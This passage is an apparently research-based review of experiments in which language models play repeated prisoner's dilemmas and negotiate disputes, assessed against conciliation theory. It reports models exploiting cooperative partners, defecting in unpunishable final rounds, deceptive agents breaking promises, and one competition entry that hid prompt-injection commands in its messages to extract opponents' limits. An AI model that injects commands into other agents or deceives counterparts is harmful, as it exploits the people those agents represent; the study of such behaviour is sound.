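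Cases chosen because they succeeded cannot show how often conciliation works. Kriesberg also looked at failures and found that peace initiatives often go unanswered because the other side dismisses them as tricks. In both the American-Soviet and Egyptian-Israeli conflicts, he found that more attempts at de-escalation failed than succeeded. Many of the failures, including Sadat's proposal of February 1971, lacked a striking gesture. But the Soviet Union made such a gesture in 1979, when it conspicuously reduced its forces in East Germany, and gained little from it. The Austrian State Treaty and the détente of the early 1970s, meanwhile, came about without a grand opening move. Kriesberg concluded that several favourable conditions have to coincide, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributes.

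An opponent may also not want a settlement. Evangelista's *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* examines the Soviet-American disarmament talks of the mid-1950s as a test of both GRIT and tit-for-tat. By May 1955 the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty, but the talks failed. Declassified documents indicate that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time, so the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When one side lacks that preference, the other can follow Osgood's advice to be patient, clear and trustworthy and still get nothing in return.

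## Repeated games between language models

Most experiments on GRIT and related strategies had a person play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a programmed opponent. Researchers now run the same game with a language model in the person's place, and often a second model as the opponent. The payoffs are fixed, the software records every move, and a model can play thousands of matches at little cost. Researchers can then measure how often a model retaliates (defects after the opponent defects), how often it forgives (cooperates after the opponent defects), and how long a pair takes to return to mutual cooperation.

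When players can only cooperate or defect, defection can become more frequent but not harsher, so the closest thing to escalation is mutual defection that continues after its cause has gone. Even that is ambiguous, because a player may be defecting only to protect itself, and a selfish player who knows which round is the last should defect from the start. A conciliator also can't make a small concession to test the response. It can only change how many rounds it cooperates in. Betz's six-choice game with people avoided both problems, but none of the experiments below used a similar game.

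### GPT-4 and the partner that defected once

Akata, Schulz and colleagues ran one of the earliest of these experiments in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. They posted a first version in May 2023 and published the journal article in 2025, so the models are old: GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The models were told that each match had ten rounds. In each round, both players scored 8 points if they both cooperated and 5 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the other player scored 0.

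One scripted opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated with it in the first round and defected in every later round. GPT-4 cooperated throughout against a copy of itself and against an opponent that always cooperated. Self-play alone would have made GPT-4 look like a dependable partner, because neither copy defected and so the games didn't test whether GPT-4 would forgive a defection.

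To check whether their wording had caused the result, the researchers changed the order and labels of the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, lengthened the matches and added cover stories. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in almost every version.

This looks like a grudge, but it was also profitable. GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting for nine rounds against a partner that kept cooperating, whereas nine rounds of mutual cooperation would have earned it 72. When told beforehand that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which suggests exploitation more than retaliation. Testing it against an opponent that punished continued defection would have separated the two motives, because holding a grudge would then have lost it points.

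GPT-4 started to cooperate again when the researchers added a sentence telling it that the other player could make mistakes. They took the idea from research on people, who also forgive more readily when they know mistakes are possible. The sentence did not change the payoffs, and GPT-4 would still have earned more by defecting. It may have treated the first defection as an accident, or the sentence as a hint to be lenient.

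*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) describes a similar reluctance in five-round matches where the researcher told each GPT player to care about fairness or to be selfish. Pairs of fair players cooperated almost all the time, mixed pairs less than 20 per cent of the time, and selfish pairs less than 10 per cent. But fair players, like selfish ones, seldom went back to cooperating after a round of mutual defection.

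### How models respond to the last round

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) recorded nearly 32,000 decisions in seven tournaments, using the 5, 3, 1 and 0 payoffs set out earlier. Every player met every other player, and after each of five phases the higher-scoring strategies gained copies and the lower-scoring ones lost them. After each round, the match had a fixed probability of ending, which the models knew.

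The table gives the percentage of rounds in which each model cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. Both tournaments had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round. In the mixed tournament, two models played alongside ten conventional strategies such as tit-for-tat. In the other, three models played one another, a random player and a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy.

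| Model and tournament | Both had cooperated | Only the opponent had defected | Only the model had defected | Both had defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, mixed | 99.2 | 15.5 | 33.3 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mixed | 99.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, three models | 99.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, three models | 99.2 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 15.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, three models | 98.7 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 39.7 |

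All three models almost always continued mutual cooperation, so they rarely started a conflict, but they differed in how they responded once somebody had defected. For a player considering conciliation, the most useful column covers rounds that followed a defection by the model alone, because a player who cooperates unilaterally during mutual defection puts the opponent in that position. In those rounds, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated about 65 per cent of the time and Gemini about 16 per cent. The column also includes cases where the model had just broken a run of cooperation, so it is only a rough measure of the response to conciliation.

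These rates imply that two copies of Claude 3 Haiku would take about 4 rounds on average to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, two of GPT-4o mini about 14, and two of Gemini about 48. This calculation assumes that each copy looks only at the last round and follows its model's rates from the three-model tournament. The matches averaged fewer than ten rounds, so two copies of Gemini that fell into mutual defection would usually have stayed there until the end.

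However, forgiveness rates depend on the opponents as well as on the model. GPT-4o mini was three times as forgiving in the three-model tournament as in the mixed one. When the researchers kept a random player in the mixed field throughout, GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 15.5 to 23.4 per cent and Gemini's from 3.4 to 11.0 per cent. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini had learned to forgive random defections, but the different mix of opponents is a simpler explanation. Each prompt contained the history of the current match only, so a model could not know who else was in the tournament.

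Payne and Alloui-Cros also show that a highly cooperative model can die out among hostile ones. In one tournament, each match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after every round, so most matches lasted a single round and defectors rarely faced punishment. Gemini cooperated in 2.2 per cent of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 95.7 per cent. GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase, and Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places. The two models' average scores over the tournament were close, at 2.21 and 2.17 points a move, but the rule for assigning copies of each strategy squared its relative score, which magnified small differences.

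Cooperation was much less risky in longer matches. In the mixed tournament, GPT-4o mini grew from two copies to three while Gemini stayed at two. In the three-model tournament, the very forgiving Claude 3 Haiku went from four copies to five, Gemini from four to six, and GPT-4o mini from four to three. The researchers ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two copies could be due to chance.

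### Differences between companies and generations

According to the literature review in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), several recent studies found that language models cooperate considerably more than people do. An early example, *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. This generalisation no longer holds, because *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven companies and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

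A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or generation, but successive models from one company could still differ sharply. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 had a rate of 48.4 per cent. Among Google's Flash models, the rate rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. A conciliatory policy tuned to one version of an opponent's model could therefore fail against the next.

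Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated after the opponent had cooperated and after the opponent had defected, in per cent:

| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5 | 2.8 |
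| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The upper four models behave much like tit-for-tat, and even the most cooperative of them forgives fewer than one defection in twenty. Two such players would be prone to the retaliation echo. The two small GPT-5 models hardly react to the opponent, so conciliation would have little effect on them. Llama 3.3 cooperated slightly more after a defection, which an opponent could exploit.

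The forgiveness figures probably understate how lenient the models would be with a partner that had defected only once. Affonso pooled the results over many opponents, including one that always defects, and refusing to forgive that opponent is sensible. Affonso also counted every defection by the opponent, whatever the model itself had done, so the figures are not comparable with those of Payne and Alloui-Cros for rounds in which only the opponent had defected. The most advanced models played each game once against each opponent, and all their opponents were scripted strategies, so the data do not show how two of these models would play each other.

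The models knew that matches lasted ten rounds, and their behaviour at the end helps to explain why they cooperated. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its moves up to the ninth round and in none in the tenth, when the opponent could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of its moves in the tenth. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as an end in itself, but acknowledges that it may not reason backwards from the last round. With an opponent like Gemini 3 Pro, a conciliator needs to remain able to retaliate, as Osgood advised, and should avoid a known final round.

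### Long runs of cooperation, and a false decline

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected one of their earlier studies in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. Seven models had played 400 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in every pairing and against themselves. They could exchange messages, and the software did not tell them that each match would last 15 rounds. Among valid answers, the cooperation rate started at about 0.95 and was still about 0.90 in the last five rounds.

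A software fault caused most of the fall in cooperation to 0.76 in the uncorrected records, although a spiral would look roughly the same in this game. The researchers had capped the length of each answer, and one model, Kimi K2, often reached the cap during its hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The program recorded each blank answer as a defection, and these blanks made up 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves. The simulation in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) carries the same risk because it counts an unreadable answer as a defection after one retry.

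The fault also created an accidental experiment, because Kimi K2's opponents saw the blanks as real defections and had to respond to them. Comparing their replies to Kimi K2 with their replies to other partners would show how strongly they retaliated, which can't be seen from the overall average.

Smaller models can also cooperate for long periods. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, over 100 rounds with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. With a fixed partner, Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round, Gemma in 93 per cent and Phi in 28 per cent, compared with 56.1 per cent for people in an earlier experiment. When partners changed from round to round, cooperation fell to 28.5 per cent among people, stayed at 100 per cent for Qwen and rose to 50 per cent for Phi.

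The human comparison is loose, partly because the prompt told the models that they were human decision-makers with a limited ability to work out the best strategy. Qwen's perfect record also doesn't show how it would handle conflict, because a player that forgives everything and one that never forgives would both produce that record if neither partner ever defected.

Communication does not guarantee cooperation. Anthropic saw communicating agents all defect at once and end up worse off, the opposite outcome from the audited matches, though it gives no figures for the case. This was not a spiral of retaliation, because none of the agents was responding to another's defection.

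### Matches with errors and scripted betrayals

Few experiments introduce an error or a planned betrayal into a match and then track how the models respond, although this is the most direct way to test for a spiral within the game. Akata and colleagues' one-time defector is an early example. The closest recent test is *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), which used Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google. The agents did not know that matches would last 30 rounds. The software reversed each chosen move with a probability of 10 per cent, so about one round in five contained at least one unintended move. Each agent also had a private character (neutral, benevolent or deceptive). Each pairing played 15 matches with messages and 15 without.

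The researchers trace one silent match between two neutral agents. Both cooperated until round 6, when one defected to test the other. They then copied each other's moves out of step, each returning to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 both had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected in every round until round 30. This is about as close to a spiral as a game with only two possible moves can come, because defection became more frequent and continued after the test that started it, while each agent grew more convinced that the other was hostile. But this is a single match, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

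Overall, a neutral agent returned to cooperation after only 9 per cent of rounds of mutual defection without messages, compared with 22 per cent with messages. In one match with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, and one wrote that it was defecting for now but hoped that both could cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in round 18 and mostly continued to do so. The message partly served the purpose of an announcement in GRIT, although the agent stated a hope and did not commit itself to cooperating first.

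The neutral agents' messages were reliable: they broke only about 1 per cent of their promises to cooperate, while the deceptive agents broke 84 per cent. In two-player matches, this deception eventually destroyed trust and left both sides defecting, so the deceiver did badly too.

Deceivers gained much more in a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, where the other players could not withhold the benefits from a single cheat. When three benevolent agents shared the resource with one deceptive agent, messages raised the deceiver's payoff from 3.76 to 7.13 a round and lowered each benevolent agent's payoff from 2.14 to 1.38. Announcements therefore seem to help most when listeners can punish false ones.

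Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, studied errors less directly. Four models wrote complete strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude and turned them into computer programs. The programs then played matches of 1,000 rounds, with and without a 10 per cent chance that a move would flip. A simulation used the scores to determine which attitude would take over a population of twelve players that started with four of each attitude.

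Errors helped the aggressive strategies in all twelve combinations of model and prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the basic prompt, aggressive players took over in 2 per cent of simulations without errors and 24 per cent with them. When GPT-5.4 Mini had criticised and rewritten its own strategies, errors reduced the share of simulations that cooperative players won from 70 to 42 per cent. Cooperative programs retaliating against each other's accidental defections could explain this. But the simulations show only which attitude wins, and aggressive programs may also have gained in other ways, such as by scoring better against cooperative ones. The models also wrote their strategies in advance, and they might behave differently if they decided round by round.

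In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) tested models against scripted opponents that changed strategy mid-match. When an opponent switched from cooperation to defection, the models' cooperation rate dropped by about 20 per cent and then slowly recovered. This result is hard to build on. Singh and colleagues do not name the models, and they write in one passage that the models adapt faster than people and in another that they adapt more slowly. The human comparison rests on ten participants. The switch to defection also cannot show whether a model forgives, because the opponent never returns to cooperation.

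### Do the models recognise the game?

Many books and articles describe the prisoner's dilemma and the success of tit-for-tat, so the models' training data almost certainly includes both. A model that opens with cooperation and answers defection with defection may be repeating well-known advice, in which case its moves are weak evidence of how it would act in an unfamiliar conflict.

*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) tested this by swapping the payoffs so that the move called "cooperate" became the selfish one. GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo each made 20 opening moves under each version of the instructions. When the instructions named the game, both models chose "cooperate" every time, with either set of payoffs. In the swapped game, that move betrayed their partner, and in the reasoning that Ong quotes, both models explained it by citing tit-for-tat.

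Leaving out the game's name helped only partly. When it reasoned before answering, GPT-4o chose the now generous option in 35 per cent of the swapped trials, and Mistral-Nemo did so in 15 per cent. GPT-4o's reasoning showed that it still recognised the game. When Ong also replaced the two words with the letters X and Y, the figures rose to 100 and 75 per cent. The experiment shows that recognising a game can override its payoffs, but it covers only first moves by older models and does not measure the effect on retaliation or forgiveness.

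Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorisation cannot explain their results, because matches ended at random and the models faced other language models as well as familiar strategies. The models also discussed both the opponent and the chance of another round in their written reasons. The strongest evidence is that the models behaved differently from one another and that Gemini almost stopped cooperating when matches became very short, which a single memorised rule would not produce. But a model can recognise the game and still adjust its play, and some of the written reasons the paper quotes mention the prisoner's dilemma by name.

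Akata and colleagues labelled the moves with arbitrary letters, as did Affonso, which avoids the problem Ong found with the words themselves. GPT-4 also still refused to forgive when Akata and colleagues added cover stories, so its refusal cannot be merely a reaction to the word "defect", though it may have recognised the payoffs. Affonso planned similar checks with cover stories but did not run them at scale.

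Wording may also matter much more for some models than for others. In a separate bluffing game, Pechon-Elkins and Chun replaced a narrative description of the rules with plainer descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept bluffing at a rate of about 0.59, while GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 0.08 to at least 0.65. The new descriptions also made the legal moves more prominent, so removing the story may not have caused the increase.

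Recognizing the game could bias the results in either direction. A model that recalls tit-for-tat's reputation may open more generously than it would in a real dispute, and it may also retaliate more promptly. Two agents arguing over a contract or a late delivery have no equally famous strategy to copy, and they can vary how harsh their demands and threats are.

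## Bargaining and dispute conversations

Harsher language and larger demands do not always go together. A buyer can politely ask for double the refund they first requested, and a seller can improve an offer while calling the buyer a liar. Research on disputes between people has mostly measured language. A recent study of bargaining between language models measured both language and demands, and found that changes in demands separated failed talks from successful ones more clearly than the tone of replies did.

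### Anger between buyers and sellers

*KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of typed disputes involving 4,061 people from more than 75 countries. One person plays a buyer who ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The other plays the seller, who believes that the listing was accurate and that all sales are final. Each learns that the other has posted a damaging review. They can discuss a refund, the removal of either review, and who should apologise. Beforehand, each person divides 100 points among these issues by how much they care about each, and the points they win determine a bonus of up to $3. After eight messages, either side can make a final offer or walk away.

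About 18 per cent of these disputes ended in an impasse, compared with 3.5 per cent in CaSiNo, an earlier collection of deal-making conversations. Hale and colleagues attribute the gap to the anger and entrenched positions that disputes produce. People making a deal want to gain something and can often find another partner, whereas people in a dispute are already tied to each other and at least one feels wronged. In earlier experiments, anger tended to win concessions in deal-making but provoke retaliation in disputes.

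The two collections also differ in their scenarios and incentives, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap was due to anger. Participants in the jersey dispute still earned $0.70 if they reached an impasse, so someone who expected to win fewer than about 23 of their 100 points would earn more by walking away, even if they were calm.

Some of the failures do look like spirals. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one in which the seller offers $50 for the jersey's return and asks for an apology. The two argue about what the listing said. The seller threatens to update the bad review, the buyer threatens to post a screenshot, the seller threatens to report the buyer for fraud, and the buyer threatens to go to the Attorney General, after which the seller walks away.

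To look for this pattern across the whole collection, Hale and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the intensity of anger, compassion, sadness, joy, fear and surprise in every message from 0 to 1, given the conversation up to that point and a few worked examples. They averaged the scores at each turn, separately for buyers and sellers and for disputes that ended in agreement or impasse. Buyers generally started out angrier than sellers. In the failed disputes, sellers returned the anger and buyers became angrier, whereas in the resolved ones sellers did not return it and buyers calmed down.

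These curves show two of the signs of a spiral, since hostility rose over the turns and each side's anger followed the other's. But they are averages over conversations that the researchers sorted by outcome, and nobody controlled how the sellers replied. A seller who had already decided to refuse everything might write angry messages and fail to settle without the anger causing the failure.

The follow-up by Rakshit and colleagues covers 21,681 messages from 2,025 disputes, 19 per cent of which ended in an impasse. This time GPT-4o divided a total weight of 1 among the six emotions and a neutral category. A conversation's average anger score correlated at 0.54 with the frustration participants reported afterwards, compared with 0.29 for an older emotion classifier. GPT-4o and three other language models also matched human ratings of 100 of the messages better than the older classifier did.

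The resolved and failed disputes diverged almost immediately after the first exchange. Sellers who later reached a settlement showed more compassion at the start, and their buyers returned it, while sellers in failed disputes showed little. Early sympathy is an attractive conciliatory step because it costs the seller no money. Methods that choose conciliatory instructions during a conversation could also use an early divergence to intervene before the parties become less willing to compromise.

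Several things weaken the case that compassion caused the settlements. Sellers may have been sympathetic because they already meant to settle, or because the buyer's first message was mild. A message scored with more weight on anger also has less left for compassion, so the compassion result partly repeats the anger result. Rakshit and colleagues found an impasse rate of 33 per cent in the quarter of disputes with the most reported frustration and 6 per cent in the quarter with the least. But people reported their frustration after the dispute, when a failure to settle could have affected how they remembered it.

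Some participants unknowingly argued with GPT-4, because the software paired them with it when no human partner appeared within seven minutes. Hale and colleagues left these exchanges out of their analysis of anger, although the conversations could show whether a person and a model return each other's hostility.

### The same dispute between models

Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, gave the jersey dispute to pairs of models and compared the results with 248 of the human conversations. They ran 500 disputes between two copies of GPT-4o mini, 250 between copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 250 between copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave each agent a personality described by 15 adjectives, three for each of the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. They drew these personalities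 from the distribution among the human participants.

The researchers measured outcomes by how many points each side won, whether it accepted an offer and whether it walked away. To measure strategies, they had GPT-4o classify the statements in each conversation using a scheme from negotiation research. Threats, accusations and appeals to rules or fairness counted as competitive; proposals, concessions, statements of needs and expressions of optimism as cooperative; and facts and procedural remarks as neutral. GPT-4o's labels were right 81 per cent of the time in a check on 25 human conversations.

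Kwon and colleagues then calculated three rates from the order of the turns:

| Rate | Partner's last turn | Speaker's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive reciprocity | Competitive | Competitive |
| De-escalation | Competitive | Not competitive |
| Escalation | Not competitive | Competitive |

Their escalation rate measures how often a speaker introduces hostility, not whether a spiral follows. Competitive reciprocity comes closer to measuring the retaliation that keeps a spiral going, but it does not record whether the second threat was worse than the first.

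The models differed from one another as much as from people. GPT-4o mini escalated readily and responded strongly to competitive turns. Claude rarely escalated and usually answered a competitive turn with something milder. People used a more even mix of escalating and milder replies. All three models reciprocated cooperative moves more consistently than people did. They also relied more on proposals and concessions, while people argued about the facts first and made proposals later.

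The prompt probably explains part of this contrast. It told the models to offer a clear trade-off whenever they rejected an offer, to shift strategy if the partner firmly refused an issue, and to negotiate over at least three issues. An agent with those instructions will make many proposals and concessions whatever its own tendencies are. The differences between the three models are better evidence of their own tendencies, because all three had the same instructions. Those differences suggest that the choice of model affects how readily a dispute turns hostile, but the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and each negotiated only with copies of itself.

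Sellers also had a higher escalation rate than buyers. After allowing for personality, the gap was about 16 percentage points among people, 22 for GPT-4o mini, 14 for Claude and 7 for Gemini. The coding scheme explains much of the apparent conflict with the finding that buyers are the angrier party. It counts appeals to rules as competitive, even when a seller calmly cites a no-refunds policy. Among people, sellers made many more such appeals than buyers did, and slightly fewer threats.

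None of the five personality traits predicted how many points people won or how often they escalated. But in all three models, more agreeable agents won fewer points, and in GPT-4o mini and Claude they also escalated less. A developer can therefore make those two models less hostile with a few adjectives, but the agent will win fewer points. At least with Claude, its opponent will also win more, since Claude won more when its partner was agreeable. This resembles the weakness of unconditional cooperation in the experiments with people, because an adjective applies to every turn and is not an instruction to become firmer when the other side takes advantage.

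### Driving agents that bargain over road space

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) gives a clearer measure of escalation. It used two copies of Gemma 3 12B, the small Google model from the repeated games with random errors. One agent represented all the autonomous vehicles on a road and the other all the human-driven ones. The agents bargained over how much of the road each group should have, but did not drive any vehicles.

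In every round, each agent claimed a share between 0 and 1 and sent a message. It also wrote a target and a note, both hidden from the other agent. If the two claims added up to 1 or less, each agent received what it had claimed. Otherwise the talks went to another round, up to a maximum of five, and each extra round reduced the value of any settlement by 10 per cent. If the fifth round ended without agreement, the software divided the road in proportion to the density of each group's traffic.

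Under these rules every breakdown was wasteful, because a deal that was better for both sides always existed. In an ordinary sale, by contrast, an impasse is the right result when the buyer's highest price is below the seller's lowest. Delay was wasteful too. By the fifth round a share was worth only 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of its original value, so both sides would have earned about half as much again by agreeing to the same proportional split at the start.

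The researchers told some agents to get as much road as possible and others to seek a fair division. They also varied the traffic densities and whether the agents received technical information about traffic. Of 1,080 negotiations, 750 ended in agreement and 330 broke down. The published percentages imply these counts for each combination of instructions:

| Instructions | Agreements | Breakdowns |
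|---|---|---|
| Both agents aggressive | 83 | 187 |
| Only the human-driven side fair | 169 | 101 |
| Only the autonomous side fair | 229 | 41 |
| Both agents fair | 269 | 1 |

Making one agent fair while the other stayed aggressive raised the agreement rate from 31 per cent to 63 or 85 per cent, depending on which side was fair. This is the study's best evidence that one side can prevent a breakdown by itself, because the researchers set the instructions in advance. However, it does not show which side gave up more to reach agreement, and the fair agent may have let the aggressive one take most of the road.

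To measure escalation, Zhou and colleagues had Gemma label the attitude of each message. They recorded what they call conflict escalation when one agent pressed the other to change its position, or dismissed that position as unreasonable, and the other responded by claiming more than before. This happened at least once in each of the 330 breakdowns, but in only 20 of the 750 agreements (2.7 per cent).

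Zhou and colleagues warn that this association does not show that escalation caused the breakdowns. One problem is that agreements were usually much shorter than breakdowns, and an agent cannot raise its claim in the first round because it has no earlier claim to exceed. The agents took 4,958 turns in total. The 330 breakdowns each lasted five rounds of two turns, or 3,300 turns altogether, which leaves 1,658 turns for the 750 agreements. At least 671 agreements must therefore have closed in the first round. At most 79 lasted long enough to show the pattern, and 20 did, so the rate among these longer agreements was at least 25 per cent.

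The comparison is still uneven after this correction, because longer negotiations give the pattern more chances to appear. Five rounds contain eight turns in which an agent could raise its claim after a confrontational message, while two rounds contain only two. If each of those turns had a 40 per cent chance of showing the pattern, whether the talks went well or badly, it would appear in 98 per cent of five-round negotiations and 64 per cent of two-round ones.

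The instructions could also have caused the breakdowns. More than half came from pairs in which both agents were told to be aggressive, and only one came from a pair told to be fair. An agent told to take as much road as possible could send dismissive messages, raise its claims and fail to reach a deal, even if the messages themselves provoked nothing. The measure also overlaps with the outcome, since a higher claim widens the gap the two sides have to close. A fairer test would compare negotiations that had the same instructions and had reached the same round, or would script one agent's messages.

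The replies to individual messages are more informative, because they depend less on how long the talks lasted. In negotiations that ended in agreement, an agent under pressure to change its position lowered its claim 52 per cent of the time and raised it 42 per cent of the time. In breakdowns, it lowered its claim 24 per cent of the time and raised it 67 per cent of the time. Tone hardly differed, with agents answering pressure with more pressure in 43 per cent of cases in agreements and 42 per cent in breakdowns. Agents could keep arguing and still settle if their claims moved closer together. However, the figures for agreements come from few conversations, because most agreements were reached so quickly.

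### A concession that the other side answered with a demand

One of the breakdowns that Zhou and colleagues reproduce is a small test of conciliation. Both agents had aggressive instructions. The autonomous side, which spoke first in each round, had more than three times the traffic density of the human-driven side.

| Round | Claim for autonomous vehicles | Claim for human-driven vehicles | Total |
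|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.15 |

The autonomous side made a concession in every round after the first, and the human-driven side raised its claim by the same amount each time. By round 4, the autonomous side had conceded enough to accept the other's opening claim of 0.30, but the other now wanted 0.45. This one-sided escalation hurt the human-driven side. Returning to 0.30 in round 4 would have closed the deal and given it a share worth about 0.22 after the deduction for delay, but the breakdown left it with about 0.15.

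The concessions may have failed because of how the messages presented them. In round 2, the autonomous side lowered its claim from 0.85 to 0.80 but wrote that its bid "remains at 0.80", and argued that the other side needed less space. The human-driven side then complained in a private note of "repeated insistence on 0.80" and called it a power play. It had mistaken a concession for a refusal to move, much as Jervis said that governments overlook cooperative acts. Osgood's rule that the initiator should announce and label each step is meant to prevent this mistake.

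A clear label might not have been enough. In round 4, the autonomous side said it was reducing its claim to reach an acceptable solution, and the other side dismissed this in its private notes as "a stalling tactic". When the autonomous side made its first concession, it had also said that the other side needed less space. The other side privately called this patronising, so the concession fell short of Osgood's rule against mixing conciliation with hostility. The autonomous side then kept conceding by the same amount each time its opponent claimed more, although Osgood's rules call for a graded response to an attack. The example therefore shows how unplanned concessions can fail, and GRIT remains untested in this setting.

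Another breakdown looks more like a spiral. The two claims added up to 1.05 in the first round, then 1.13, 1.15, 1.30 and 1.42, while the messages moved from reasoned argument to dismissal, pressure and finally a threat. Zhou and colleagues present these conversations as illustrations and do not count how many of the 330 breakdowns followed each pattern.

Suspicion alone did not produce either result. In one negotiation, two fair agents reached agreement in the third round even though the private notes also showed distrust. The autonomous side took a concession as a sign that the other was "not genuinely seeking a balanced outcome", and later suspected that a further concession was a ploy, but it still lowered its own claim each time. Across the study, the private note and the public message expressed the same attitude in only 44.5 per cent of turns, so researchers who read only the messages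 would misjudge what the agents wrote about each other in private.

### Warmth and dominance in large tournaments

In the largest bargaining experiments, the parties start without a grievance. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition led from MIT in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, and each negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The early version of the paper reports about 120,000 negotiations, while MIT Sloan puts the total for the published version at more than 180,000.

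GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs, and for dominance, meaning assertive and competitive behaviour. Warm agents reached agreement more often. In the lease and job negotiations, where the sides could gain by trading one issue for another, they also earned more points overall. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones. Dominant agents earned more in the deals they made but reduced the total value the two sides shared. Dominance had no significant effect on whether the sides reached a deal.

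Warm agents earn less per deal, but this could be because they also close harder negotiations, rather than because their opponents exploit them. Suppose a cold agent closes the 6 easiest of 10 negotiations at 60 points each, while a warm agent closes the same 6 at 60 points and 3 harder ones at 40. The warm agent averages about 53 points per deal, compared with 60 for the cold agent, but collects 480 points in total, compared with 360. Real concessions could also explain some of the lower earnings per deal.

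Warmth in this competition was a fixed style that did not depend on how the other side behaved. The result is good evidence that friendly instructions help agents avoid impasses, although people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. It provides little evidence about whether friendliness can stop hostility once it has begun. Each pair also met with no memory of earlier dealings, so an agent that treated its opponent badly did not face that opponent again.

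One entry went beyond hard bargaining by using prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal the worst terms they would accept. It then pressed for terms at that limit. It claimed more value than any other agent but ranked in the bottom 4 per cent for opponent satisfaction. A conciliatory agent that shares information freely would be an easy target for such an opponent.

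Researchers at other universities are running similar contests. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark with a Yale co-author, is designed to rank language models by how well they bargain. It combines 167 negotiations between people at a business school with more than 25,000 by language model agents, and treats a contest between models as harder to game than a fixed exam.

In December 2026, Yale also announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The announcement, as reported in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations* (2026), promises clear answers about which model comes out ahead and why, but names neither the models nor the winner. A ranking of the models by bargaining success would not show whether the losing side escalated or whether the failed talks involved escalation.

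### Spiral or deadlock

A high rate of impasse is not evidence of escalation, because a price negotiation can fail without it, for instance when both agents hold out for a better offer until they run out of time. In the MIT competition, the agent with the best overall results planned carefully before it spoke and reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations, which was among the highest rates. It still failed about as often as the angry buyers and sellers in the jersey dispute, although its opponents had no reason to be angry.

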